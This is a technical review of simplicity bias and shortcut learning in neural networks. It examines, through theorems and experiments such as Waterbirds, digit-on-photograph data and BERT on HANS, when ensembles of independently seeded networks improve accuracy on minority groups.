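"Simple" needs a definition that does not depend on what networks learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer linear pieces to get the best possible accuracy from it. In the paper's *linear* feature, one class has values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a *slab* feature, the values fall in $k$ separate regions that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes $k-1$ pieces. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the linear feature is simpler.

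Their theorem concerns data with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and $d-2$ noise coordinates. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its output weights have random signs and stay fixed, while its hidden weights start from small random values. There are at least order $d^2$ training examples, and each gradient step uses a batch of about that size. The loss is hinge loss, which ignores examples that the network classifies correctly by a sufficient margin.

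Under these assumptions, test error is close to zero after a constant number of steps. Each unit's weight on the linear coordinate is then about $\sqrt d$ times its weight on the slab, ignoring logarithmic factors. The slab weights barely move from their starting values.

The result holds with probability greater than $1-1/\mathrm{poly}(d)$, where $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ grows like a power of $d$. The probability is over both the starting weights and the draw of the training data, so the theorem is relevant to ensembles. When $d$ is large, nearly every seed produces a network that uses the linear coordinate. If that coordinate pointed to the wrong class in some group, success rates in that group would be close to zero.

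To find out what larger networks rely on, Shah and colleagues randomise one feature at a time, replacing its value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example and leaving the other features unchanged. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the network ignored it.

Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks ignored the slabs completely, and a wide network did so even when the data had 249 slab features and only one linear feature. The networks had enough capacity to use the slabs, since those trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy from them. On images that stack an MNIST handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, four standard image networks likewise used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

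The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable than the complex ones. Fully connected networks scored about 95% on data where a linear feature could give at most 95% accuracy and several seven-slab features could give 100%. Randomising the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Test accuracy varied by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points between runs, and a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome. Ensembles of independently trained networks did not use the complex features either.

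Solutions that use the harder feature exist, but standard training from a new seed doesn't seem to reach them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that attend to the photograph in the digit-and-photograph data. Its method treats the top-ranked components of the networks' spectra as their most important features.

### A shortcut that outruns XOR

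*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes how two features compete throughout training. Each input consists of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two values are equal (the XOR function), so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of examples. The network has two layers, both trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples.

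A hidden unit supports the shortcut only if its output weight and its weight on the shortcut have the same sign. About half the units meet this condition at first. In the others, a very short opening phase of training flips the sign of the shortcut weight, which removes the effect of unlucky starting weights.

The shortcut then grows exponentially in every unit. The XOR signal also grows at a rate proportional to its size, but its initial boost is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The network's predictions soon depend almost entirely on the shortcut. For the rest of training, which is most of the run, the network fits the majority examples with a large margin, and the shrinking gradient suppresses the XOR signal.

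If $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, even when there is enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. This holds with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for a large constant $C$, over the random choice of starting weights and batches.

The condition on $\lambda$ is demanding, since it requires the minority share to vanish as $d$ grows. With a fixed share of exceptions, the shortcut still wins early, but its growth eventually stops at the balance point derived above, where $p=1-\lambda$. The XOR signal can then catch up. In an idealised model of one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that it grows at the rate

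$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The rate is 0.28 for $\lambda=0.05$ and 0.09 for $\lambda=0.01$, so catching up takes roughly three times as long when exceptions are rarer. In the simulations with enough exceptions, several units learned the XOR signal at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. A network can thus contain both features, and the length of training affects which one prevails.

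### The optimiser changes the strength of the bias

Simplicity bias also depends on how the optimiser turns gradients into steps. Adam, an alternative to SGD, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A weight with a small but consistent gradient can then move about as fast as one with a large gradient, which should help the network learn harder features.

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two-layer networks trained on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. It proves that gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one coordinate, while a simplified Adam without momentum, which uses only the sign of each gradient, learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates and is closer to the best possible one.

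In experiments on handwritten digits with a coloured patch in the corner, the patch colours were swapped at test time. Accuracy was 66.6% for networks trained with SGD and 86% for those trained with Adam. On images that stacked a digit with a photograph, where the digit matched the label in 95% of cases, worst-group accuracy was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam. Networks trained with Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

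A seed ensemble doesn't benefit from this contrast, because its members share an optimiser. Even 14.17% is far below 50%. If the same group was worst in every run, a majority vote of such networks could reach at most about 28% accuracy on that group, which is twice their mean accuracy.

### Three directions in Waterbirds

Most of the evidence so far comes from constructed features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias without naming the features in advance. It calls a network biased if its output depends on only a few directions in the input space, even though the remaining directions would also support accurate classification.

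They prove that this happens in a broader class of data than Shah and colleagues considered, where the coordinates are independent given the label and exactly one is linearly separable. If training converges and some technical conditions hold, gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer leads to the same classifier from every random start, and that classifier uses only the linearly separable coordinate.

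On Waterbirds, a small network with 100 hidden units reached 91.88% accuracy when trained on the 2,048 output features of a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy was still 91.47% when all but three directions of each image's features were replaced with those of another image, but fell to 62.51% when only those three were replaced. A new network trained without the three directions still reached high accuracy, so the first network had not used all the useful information in the features.

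Morwani and colleagues also compared independently trained networks, which is more relevant to ensembles. On average, the less accurate network in a pair also made 97.1% of the more accurate network's mistakes. Within each class, the correlation between the two networks' output scores was 99.66%.

If both networks err on 8.12% of the images, that overlap implies they disagree on only about 0.5%. By the bound on disagreement, a vote could then raise overall accuracy by at most half a point. This is strong evidence of shared errors, but the frozen ResNet-50 gives every network identical features, which makes shared errors more likely. The figures also pool all groups, so the networks could disagree more often on waterbirds on land. The experiment also doesn't show that the three directions correspond to the background.

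### Which cue each network chooses

A more direct approach is to train networks on data in which several cues predict the label equally well, then test which cue they use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using images of simple objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which these cues corresponded to different labels, so each prediction showed which cue the network had used.

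The experiment used a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, with ten random initialisations. In all three architectures, close to 100% of predictions followed colour. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on every other cue, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between initialisations.

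The ranking matched a separate measure of complexity, the size of the smallest ResNet that could memorise each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation took more than 273,000, the largest size tested.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the number of solutions rather than the order of learning. Far more weight settings implement simple functions than complex ones, so a random start is more likely to lead to a simple one. To test this, they trained networks to use a particular cue, perturbed the weights and retrained them on the ambiguous data. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large perturbations, while those that had used shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour. Both explanations imply that networks trained from different seeds will adopt the same feature, and they may well describe the same process.

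The result was milder for photographs of faces. The networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender or age, and the ranking held across runs, but no cue dominated. The fully connected network also varied somewhat more between runs. None of the three cues explained the networks' near-perfect accuracy on images where the cues agreed, so the networks were probably using something else as well. When networks blend several cues, slightly changing the blend can change their predictions on individual images, which makes success rates between zero and one more likely.

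Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found strong shortcuts in real images too. They studied tissue scans, textiles, terrain and other images in which fine texture carries most of the information. The networks based most of their decisions on a few low-frequency components, such as shading, which vary slowly across the image. Removing these components from both training and test images raised ordinary test accuracy by up to 10%, so the networks had not been making full use of more predictive features. The pattern held across architectures, model sizes and training settings, in experiments that used three seeds. On CIFAR-10, however, the networks relied on the frequency components more evenly, and removing the low-frequency ones raised accuracy by only 0.6%, so the strength of the bias depends on the data.

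### Rare groups and memorised exceptions

A small minority group makes the spurious feature harder to unlearn, because the group contributes little to the average gradient. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) splits the training loss into a majority part and a minority part. It proves that when the minority part is small enough, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority loss, except at some points close to solutions that ignore the minority. Networks therefore tend to learn the majority's patterns first and the minority's late.

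They measured the delay with a ResNet-18 on a two-class image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. They first trained on the majority alone and then continued on all the data. The network took 469 epochs (passes through the data) to reach the matching full-data solution, with a standard deviation of only 9.4 over 30 runs. The distance between the two solutions was just 0.6% of the size of the weights. The time needed to learn the minority therefore varied little between runs, but this doesn't show that the runs made the same errors.

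Longer training will eventually fit the minority examples, though perhaps by memorising them rather than learning the core feature. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) illustrate this difference by training models of increasing size with extra weight on minority groups. On CelebA, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group at test time, while networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, with a simpler classifier on pretrained features, worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best model that fitted every training example. Without the extra weight, which ordinary seed ensembles also lack, worst-group error was high at every size.

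Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that require less memorisation. In Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that relies on the core feature may have to memorise more if that feature is noisy. In simulations, large models did worse on the minority group only when the majority group was big enough and the spurious feature was informative enough. When the groups were balanced, increasing model size helped.

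Memorisation might also explain some of the differences between seeds. Two networks that both rely on the background could memorise the exceptions through different incidental details, which would change their predictions on a few new birds without making either network use the core feature.

### When the harder feature can win

The theorems cover networks with one hidden layer, trained from random weights on artificial data, and in most of the theorems the simple feature predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly. Waterbirds networks are deep and pretrained, and the background predicts the wrong label in 5% of the images. "Simple" also has different meanings, based on linear pieces, parameter counts or image frequencies. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that such notions are not equivalent, so a feature could be simple in one sense and complex in another.

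Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a rule for when a network should switch to a harder feature. They treat learning as compression. A solution costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $D$ bits per training example for the predictable part of the labels that it fails to capture. With $N$ examples, the total is $L+ND$, and the core feature becomes the cheaper choice when

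$$N>\frac{L_{\mathrm{core}}-L_{\mathrm{spur}}}{D_{\mathrm{spur}}-D_{\mathrm{core}}}$$

This assumes that the core feature is more complex but also more predictive. On coloured digits, the features that trained networks used changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicted.

In Waterbirds, a background rule that is right 95% of the time leaves roughly 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, or about 1,370 bits over the 4,795 training images. By this criterion, a perfect rule based on the bird would be worth learning only if it took fewer than 1,370 extra bits to describe. That is very little for a rule that recognises birds from raw pixels, but pretraining on ImageNet may already have supplied most of the information needed.

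The same calculation may explain why Shah and colleagues' networks did not use the perfect slab features, even though there was enough data to learn those features in isolation. A slab saves one bit per example on its own, but only a tenth of a bit when the network already uses the noisy linear feature, which is uninformative on just 10% of the examples. Replacing the linear feature with a slab would therefore take about ten times as much data as learning the slab alone.

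Networks trained from different seeds should use the same feature when it has a large advantage over the other, but near the crossover, where neither feature has much advantage, small differences between runs could decide which one a network uses.

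## Ensembles tested on data with a built-in shortcut

Two studies tested whether ensembles help more when the competing features are about equally easy to learn. Both used artificial data, where the experimenter controls how hard each feature is to learn.

### One easy feature that is often uninformative

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles only on slab data, not on the images that stack a digit on a photograph. One of their two datasets has a single linear feature and many seven-slab features. The slab features predict the label perfectly, but in half of the examples the linear feature takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label.

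The ensembles combined the predictions of 3, 5 or 10 independently trained fully connected networks. The training sets were small enough for each network to overfit, and ensembling normally corrects some of the errors that overfitting causes. But every network relied on the noisy linear feature, and accuracy stayed at 75% for all three ensemble sizes.

No classifier that uses only this feature can do better. Outside the noisy band, the sign of the feature gives the label. Inside the band, both classes are equally likely at every value, so any rule is right half of the time:

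$$0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.5=0.75$$

The limit applies to ensembles too, because if every member's prediction depends only on the linear feature, so does the combined prediction. Disagreement between members wouldn't help. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of seeds predict the positive class at some value inside the band. The success rate there is $a$ for positive examples and $1-a$ for negative ones, and for an odd number of voters

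$$V_M(a)+V_M(1-a)=1$$

The ensemble's vote loses as much accuracy on one class as it gains on the other. In practice, Shah and colleagues found little disagreement between the networks, which had learned essentially the same decision boundary and misclassified the same examples.

The small training sets leave some doubt about why the networks ignored the slabs. Networks trained on the easier five-slab features, also with a small training set, reached only about 75% accuracy, so a seven-slab feature may have been too hard to learn from so little data even without a simpler feature present. Simplicity bias is still the more likely explanation, because the networks in the single-network experiments ignored the slabs even with enough data to learn them.

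### Many equally easy features

The other dataset contains only five-slab features, all equally simple and perfectly predictive. Here, networks with different random starting weights relied on different slabs. Each network overfitted and scored about 75%, but ensembles of 5 and 10 scored about 15 and 20 points higher, near 90% and 95%.

These gains are about as large as independent errors would produce. If every test example had a success rate of 0.75, a vote of five networks would be right 89.6% of the time, and a vote of ten, with ties broken at random, 95.1%. Success rates therefore seem to have been fairly even across the test set. This is plausible, because there is no particular reason to expect networks that overfit to different features to fail on the same examples.

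A single network scored about 75% on both datasets. Ensembling ten networks raised accuracy by 20 points on one dataset and did not raise it on the other. These are ordinary test accuracies, not worst-group accuracies, because the test examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. In the noisy dataset, the examples closest to a minority group are the quarter whose linear feature has the wrong sign. Networks that place their threshold at zero would misclassify all of these examples, and so would any ensemble of them.

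In the dataset with equally simple features, no feature is spurious. However, if one slab stopped predicting the label after a distribution shift, only the ensemble members that relied on it would be affected, and the others could outvote them. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but it is the most direct way seed ensembles could protect a minority group.

One suggestion, extrapolated from artificial data, is that ensembles improve accuracy in practice by pooling several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. If this is right, the benefit for a minority group depends on whether the pooled features mislead the networks on the same images. In Waterbirds, for example, one network might rely on the green of a forest and another on the texture of its leaves. Both would misjudge a waterbird on land, so combining them would not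 help.

### Digits on backgrounds that a network can memorise

Shah and colleagues' two datasets are extremes. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, covers the range between them. The task is to recognise MNIST digits shown as black silhouettes on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photographs, with none shared between digits, so a network can label every training image correctly by memorising which digit goes with each of the $10N$ photographs.

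Hidayat doubled $N$ at each step from 1 to 64, which raised the number of photographs to memorise from ten to 640. The core feature, the shape of the digit, stayed the same and was easy enough to learn that a network trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy.

An experiment by Marty and colleagues supports the idea that $N$ controls the difficulty of the shortcut. They added watermarks to images of digits, drawing the watermarks from a bank of random patterns that a network had to memorise before the watermarks became useful. As their theory predicted, networks needed more training data to switch from using the digit's shape to using the watermark when the bank was larger. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

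Hidayat used two tests in which the shortcut no longer works. The *shuffled* test keeps the training photographs but reassigns the sets among the digits, so the photographs mislead a network that has memorised them. The *unseen-background* test uses new photographs, which remove the shortcut but are also unfamiliar to the network, so the test measures more than reliance on the shortcut.

For the shuffled test, Hidayat also measured the *background-follow rate*, the share of images on which the network predicts the digit that appeared with that background in training. A network that relied entirely on memorised backgrounds would have a rate of 100%.

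Each pairing of a digit with a set of photographs is a group in the sense used for Waterbirds. The new pairings in the shuffled test are more extreme than an ordinary minority group because they have no training examples. Hidayat reports accuracy over the whole test, so accuracy could improve overall while declining for one of the ten digits.

### Accuracy with and without an ensemble

The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained with squared error. Hidayat averaged the probabilities of up to eight members and repeated each experiment 20 times, with four training runs on each of five generated datasets. The table gives the main results, with 95% confidence intervals for the largest gain on each test.

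| Test | Photographs per digit ($N$) | One network | Eight members | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 |
| Shuffled | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 (8.4 to 26.8) |
| Unseen backgrounds | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 (12.0 to 30.8) |

On the shuffled test, the gain from ensembling was largest at $N=8$ and much smaller at lower and higher values. At the lowest values of $N$, the follow rate was close to 100%, and ensembling left accuracy unchanged or slightly reduced it. From $N=32$ upwards, a single network already exceeded 91% accuracy, so ensembling had little room to improve it.

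The interval at $N=8$ is well above zero but wide. The 17.1-point gain is also the largest of seven, one for each value of $N$, and picking the largest tends to overstate the true effect. The rise and fall in the gain around $N=8$ is probably more reliable than the size of the peak.

The follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for an ensemble of eight ($N=8$). Averaging only changed how often the background determined the final answer. The members were trained in the same way as any single network, so the drop doesn't mean that they individually relied less on the background.

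The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled images still had a background that matched their digit. On those images, following the background gives the right answer. If one network and eight were about equally accurate on them, then 10.6 points of the 17.1-point improvement came from following misleading backgrounds less often. The remaining 6.5 came from fewer mistakes of other kinds, which is the ordinary benefit of averaging.

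On unseen backgrounds, the gain peaked earlier, at $N=4$. An eight-member ensemble was 25.5 points more accurate on these backgrounds than on the shuffled test (95% interval 22.6 to 29.0). A likely reason is that a familiar but misleading photograph leads every member that has memorised it towards the same wrong digit. Members have no memorised digit for an unfamiliar photograph, so their mistakes can be spread over nine wrong digits, and the correct digit can win with fewer votes.

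### Why the gain peaks at intermediate difficulty

Success rates could plausibly explain the peak, although Hidayat did not measure them image by image. When $N$ is small, networks from nearly every seed memorise the photographs, so $q(x)$ is close to zero on most shuffled images and averaging has very few correct predictions to combine. When $N$ is large, $q(x)$ is close to one almost everywhere, and few errors remain. At intermediate $N$, whether a network classifies an image correctly often depends on the seed. Averaging can then help, provided $q(x)$ is above one half for most of these images, or above a somewhat lower threshold with ten digits.

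Two other findings fit this account. Hidayat drew random subsets of two and four members from the ensembles of eight and compared their accuracies on the shuffled test. The choice of members affected accuracy most at intermediate $N$, where the gains were also largest. Marty and colleagues found that networks switch gradually from one feature to the other as training data increases, and suggest that networks near the switching point use both. Small differences between seeds could easily change individual predictions in such networks.

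At $N=8$, seeds could differ in at least two ways. Every network might use a mix of shape and background but fail on different images. Alternatively, most networks might recognise digits well while a few rely heavily on the background. In that case, the average of 71.3% would understate the accuracy of a typical network, and much of the gain would come from outvoting a few bad runs. Someone with labelled shuffled images could then get a similar improvement by discarding those runs and keeping one good network. The sensitivity to the choice of members suggests that differences between whole networks played some part.

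Success rates alone may not explain the results. Suppose that every shuffled image had the same success rate and that each prediction were either the true digit or the background's digit. At $N=8$, a vote of eight with ties broken at random would then raise accuracy from 71.3% to 89.0%, close to the 88.4% that Hidayat measured. At $N=4$, the same vote would lower accuracy from 37.5% to 24.3%, but the measured accuracy rose to 42.1%. So either success rates at $N=4$ must have varied between images, or averaging the probabilities must have favoured the correct digit in a way that voting would not.

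The results for two members point to the probabilities. Most of the gain at $N=8$ was already present with two networks, and a vote of two cannot produce any gain on average. It is right if both members are right, and if only one is, a coin toss decides:

$$q^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2q(1-q)=q$$

The improvement must have come from how the members distributed their probabilities. For example, a network that recognises the shape might give the true digit 0.8 and the background's digit 0.1, while a network that follows the background gives them 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are 0.55 and 0.30, so the ensemble predicts the true digit. If this pattern was common, networks that used the core feature were more confident on shuffled images than those that used the spurious one, which favours averaging.

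It is uncertain whether the same would happen in natural data. In Hidayat's training sets, the background always predicts the digit, so relying on it never causes a training error. LeNet learns shapes only because memorising the photographs becomes difficult. In Waterbirds, the background is easy to use but sometimes predicts the wrong class, and the networks usually start from pretrained weights. Hidayat did not test any natural dataset, so the experiment supports the idea of an intermediate peak but does not show where Waterbirds or CelebA would lie relative to it.

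### Smaller gains with cross-entropy

Squared error is an unusual loss for classification. With cross-entropy, the standard loss, the largest gain on the shuffled test was 5.3 points (95% interval 0.3 to 9.9), at $N=16$.

At $N=8$, single networks trained with cross-entropy were 33.1 points less accurate than those trained with squared error (25.0 to 40.3). For ensembles of eight, the difference grew to 51.1 points (48.7 to 53.9). Subtracting these differences from the squared-error results gives about 38.2% for one cross-entropy network and 37.3% for eight. Ensembling therefore raised accuracy by 17 points with squared error but did not raise it with cross-entropy.

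Part of the explanation is that networks trained with cross-entropy kept using the background at higher values of $N$. A single network did not exceed 50% accuracy until $N=16$, compared with $N=8$ for squared error. At $N=64$, cross-entropy was 2.7 points better. If the choice of loss only moved the transition, cross-entropy should have produced a similarly large gain at some other value of $N$. Hidayat did not test values between 8 and 16, so the true peak may lie there. Another possibility is that cross-entropy makes networks more confident when they follow the background, so averaging favours the wrong digit more often.

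The 5.3-point gain is more relevant for most practical purposes, because ordinary classifiers are more likely to use cross-entropy. Its interval barely excludes zero, and it too is the largest of seven gains.

### A larger network against two smaller ones

An ensemble of two networks takes about as much compute to train and run as one network twice the size, so a fair test should include the larger network. Hidayat made this comparison with Wide ResNets, a family of convolutional networks with skip connections between layers. The study compared two 16-layer networks, with 349,000 parameters in total, with one 28-layer network with 369,000.

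At $N=16$, the single larger network was 25.4 points more accurate on the shuffled test than the ensemble of two 16-layer networks, with a 95% interval from 7.4 to 42.5. The gap narrowed at higher $N$, once both approaches had become accurate. The ensemble was little better than one 16-layer network. Its largest gain was 2.5 points, also at $N=16$, with an interval of −0.8 to 5.9, which includes zero.

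This comparison is less secure than the LeNet results. Some Wide ResNets failed to learn the task even with the original backgrounds, and Hidayat excluded results with less than 90% accuracy on that ordinary test. At $N=16$, the filter removed 6 of 20 results for the 16-layer networks and 1 of 10 for the 28-layer network. At $N=64$, it removed half of the 16-layer results. The filter did not use accuracy on the shuffled test, but the runs that passed may still differ from the excluded ones in how much they rely on the background. For instance, memorising the photographs is enough to pass the ordinary test, so a network that fails to memorise them would be more likely to be excluded.

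Hidayat suggests that larger networks rely on the shortcut for longer because they can memorise more photographs. The comparison with LeNet fits this, since at $N=8$ a single LeNet scored 71.3% on the shuffled test, against 13.0% for the 16-layer Wide ResNet and 26.6% for the 28-layer one. But the two Wide ResNets do not, because the larger one relied less on the background, exceeding 90% accuracy at $N=32$ while the smaller one needed $N=64$. Depth, other aspects of the architecture or the shared training settings must also have mattered.

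The result of a size-matched comparison therefore depends heavily on which networks are compared. Eight LeNets together have about 496,000 parameters, somewhat more than the 28-layer Wide ResNet, and at $N=8$ they were 61.8 points more accurate. Most of that advantage came from the architecture, since one LeNet was 44.7 points ahead and the other seven added 17.1.

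## When seeds fail in different ways

Simplicity bias explains why seeds often share a failure, but identically trained networks can also fail in different ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates two reasons why a network with good test accuracy may fail elsewhere. In a *structural* failure, the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. If their judgement rests on information that the photograph doesn't otherwise contain, the most accurate predictor will use the ink. An *underspecified* failure depends on which of several equally good solutions a run finds. An ensemble can average out differences between runs, so it has more potential to reduce underspecified failures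 than structural ones.

### Equal test scores and unequal stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned a much larger network, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times from one set of pretrained weights, varying the seed and the way of drawing the initial values. They then stress-tested both sets of networks on severely corrupted versions of the ordinary test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

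| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy on ImageNet is about what chance would produce if each run's successes on different images were independent. Two ResNet-50 runs predict different classes on 16% of the 50,000 images, which would give a standard deviation of at most 0.13 points under that assumption. On pixelated images, independent successes could produce a spread of only about 0.2 points, but the measured spread is more than ten times larger. Some seeds must therefore handle pixelation better than others across many images. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated only weakly with accuracy on the corrupted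 images, so it was little help in identifying those seeds.

Disagreement also rose on ObjectNet, where two ResNet-50 runs predicted different classes for 51% of images, compared with 25% for ImageNet images of the same classes. An ensemble can therefore change more predictions, though not necessarily for the better, since a single run is right only 26% of the time.

In the study by D'Amour and colleagues, the closest equivalent to minority groups as defined here is skin types, not corrupted photographs. The researchers trained a classifier of skin conditions ten times and tested each run separately on each skin type. Accuracy varied more between runs within some skin types than it did overall. Small samples could explain the extra variation for most types, but for one type, with 798 test images, it looked more systematic (p = 0.03). The researchers describe this result as exploratory.

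The clearest evidence on spurious features comes from language. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model commonly adapted to new tasks, five times from different seeds, and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate on the ordinary test. A stress test then measured whether each network linked "she" or "he" to an occupation according to how many women work in it, even though the sentence made the answer clear. The correlation between a network's preferences and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across networks. On a second task, rating how similar two sentences are, it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate networks relied on gender about as much as the others, so the tasks did not require this shortcut.

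Accuracy can also vary between runs just because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning a smaller and a larger BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller network and 2.24 for the larger one. With unlimited test data, the estimated standard deviations would be 0.21 and 2.08. The smaller network's runs were thus almost equally good, and most of their measured spread came from which test sentences each run happened to get right. A vote can still improve on such runs if they err on different sentences.

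### One hundred networks and one shortcut

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) studies a shortcut that resembles the background in Waterbirds. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In MNLI, the training set, hypotheses that reuse the premise's words tend to follow from it, so word overlap is a spurious feature. Pairs with high overlap but no implication, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", correspond to a minority group. HANS, a separate test set, contains many such pairs.

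McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 networks from the same pretrained BERT. The networks differed only in the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples, much as Waterbirds networks would if they started from the same ImageNet weights. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On high-overlap pairs, the networks averaged 96% when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but only 28% when it didn't, with individual networks ranging from 5% to 55%.

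The next table divides these misleading pairs by sentence structure. The last column, which is calculated rather than measured, gives the expected accuracy of a vote of five if every pair with the same structure had the same success rate.

| Structure | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Vote of five, if success rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 5% |
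| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% | 33% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% | 20% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% | 41% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

On this assumption, a vote of five would lower accuracy over all the misleading pairs from 28% to about 20%, and larger ensembles would lower it further. The vote's true accuracy could be higher, because some pairs are probably easier than others due to their wording. But it cannot exceed twice the mean accuracy, whatever the success rates are, so a vote of such networks could average at most 38% on swapped subjects and objects, far below the best single run.

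The calculation treats the task as a choice between entailment and non-entailment, but the networks choose between MNLI's three labels, which are entailment, neutral and contradiction. If 40% of members chose entailment and 30% chose each of the others, entailment would win the vote even though 60% of members had rejected it. An ensemble should therefore merge neutral and contradiction into one label before voting.

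These differences were barely visible on the ordinary test. Two networks chose the same label for 93.1% of its 9,815 examples. All 100 networks were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526, which is about a third of the errors a typical network made. Exactly half of the networks were right on only eight examples.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two kinds of network among the 100. The "generalizing" networks used sentence structure with some success, while the "heuristic" networks treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. The paper also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two kinds lie in separate regions of the loss landscape, which fits the idea that small random differences early in fine-tuning can lead to quite different solutions. Even the best run was right on only 55% of the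 misleading pairs, so discarding the heuristic networks would not have solved the problem.

### What a vote inherits from its members

Combining seeds makes the outcome depend less on one lucky or unlucky run, but it helps a group only when more than half of seeds get that group right. Suppose 30% of seeds produce a network that is right on the whole group and the rest produce one that is wrong on all of it. A majority vote of 11 networks then cuts the chance of being right on the group from 30% to 7.8%. If 70% of seeds were good, the vote would raise that chance from 70% to 92.2%.

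Averaging continuous scores has a milder effect. In D'Amour and colleagues' similarity task, a network's gender association for an occupation is the difference between two scores. If an ensemble averaged the scores, its difference for each occupation would be the mean of its members' differences. It would therefore rely on gender about as much as a typical member, less than the worst seeds but more than the best.

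When D'Amour and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with their own 100 networks, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and HANS accuracy was only 0.07 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.27). Choosing the run with the best ordinary validation score would therefore be little better than choosing at random. Labelled examples from the misleading group would identify a better run, and if most seeds fail on that group, using that run alone could beat combining all of them.

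### Several spurious features instead of one

Ensembling is more promising when seeds rely on different spurious features that don't all mislead at once. Suppose three networks recognise birds by shape, but one also uses the background as a shortcut, another the lighting and the third the sharpness of the image. Shape adds 1 to the score for the correct class. Each network's shortcut adds 2 if it points to the correct class and subtracts 2 if it points to the wrong one, so the total is 3 or −1. A positive total means a correct prediction. If the scores are log-odds, 3 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for the correct class and −1 to 0.27.

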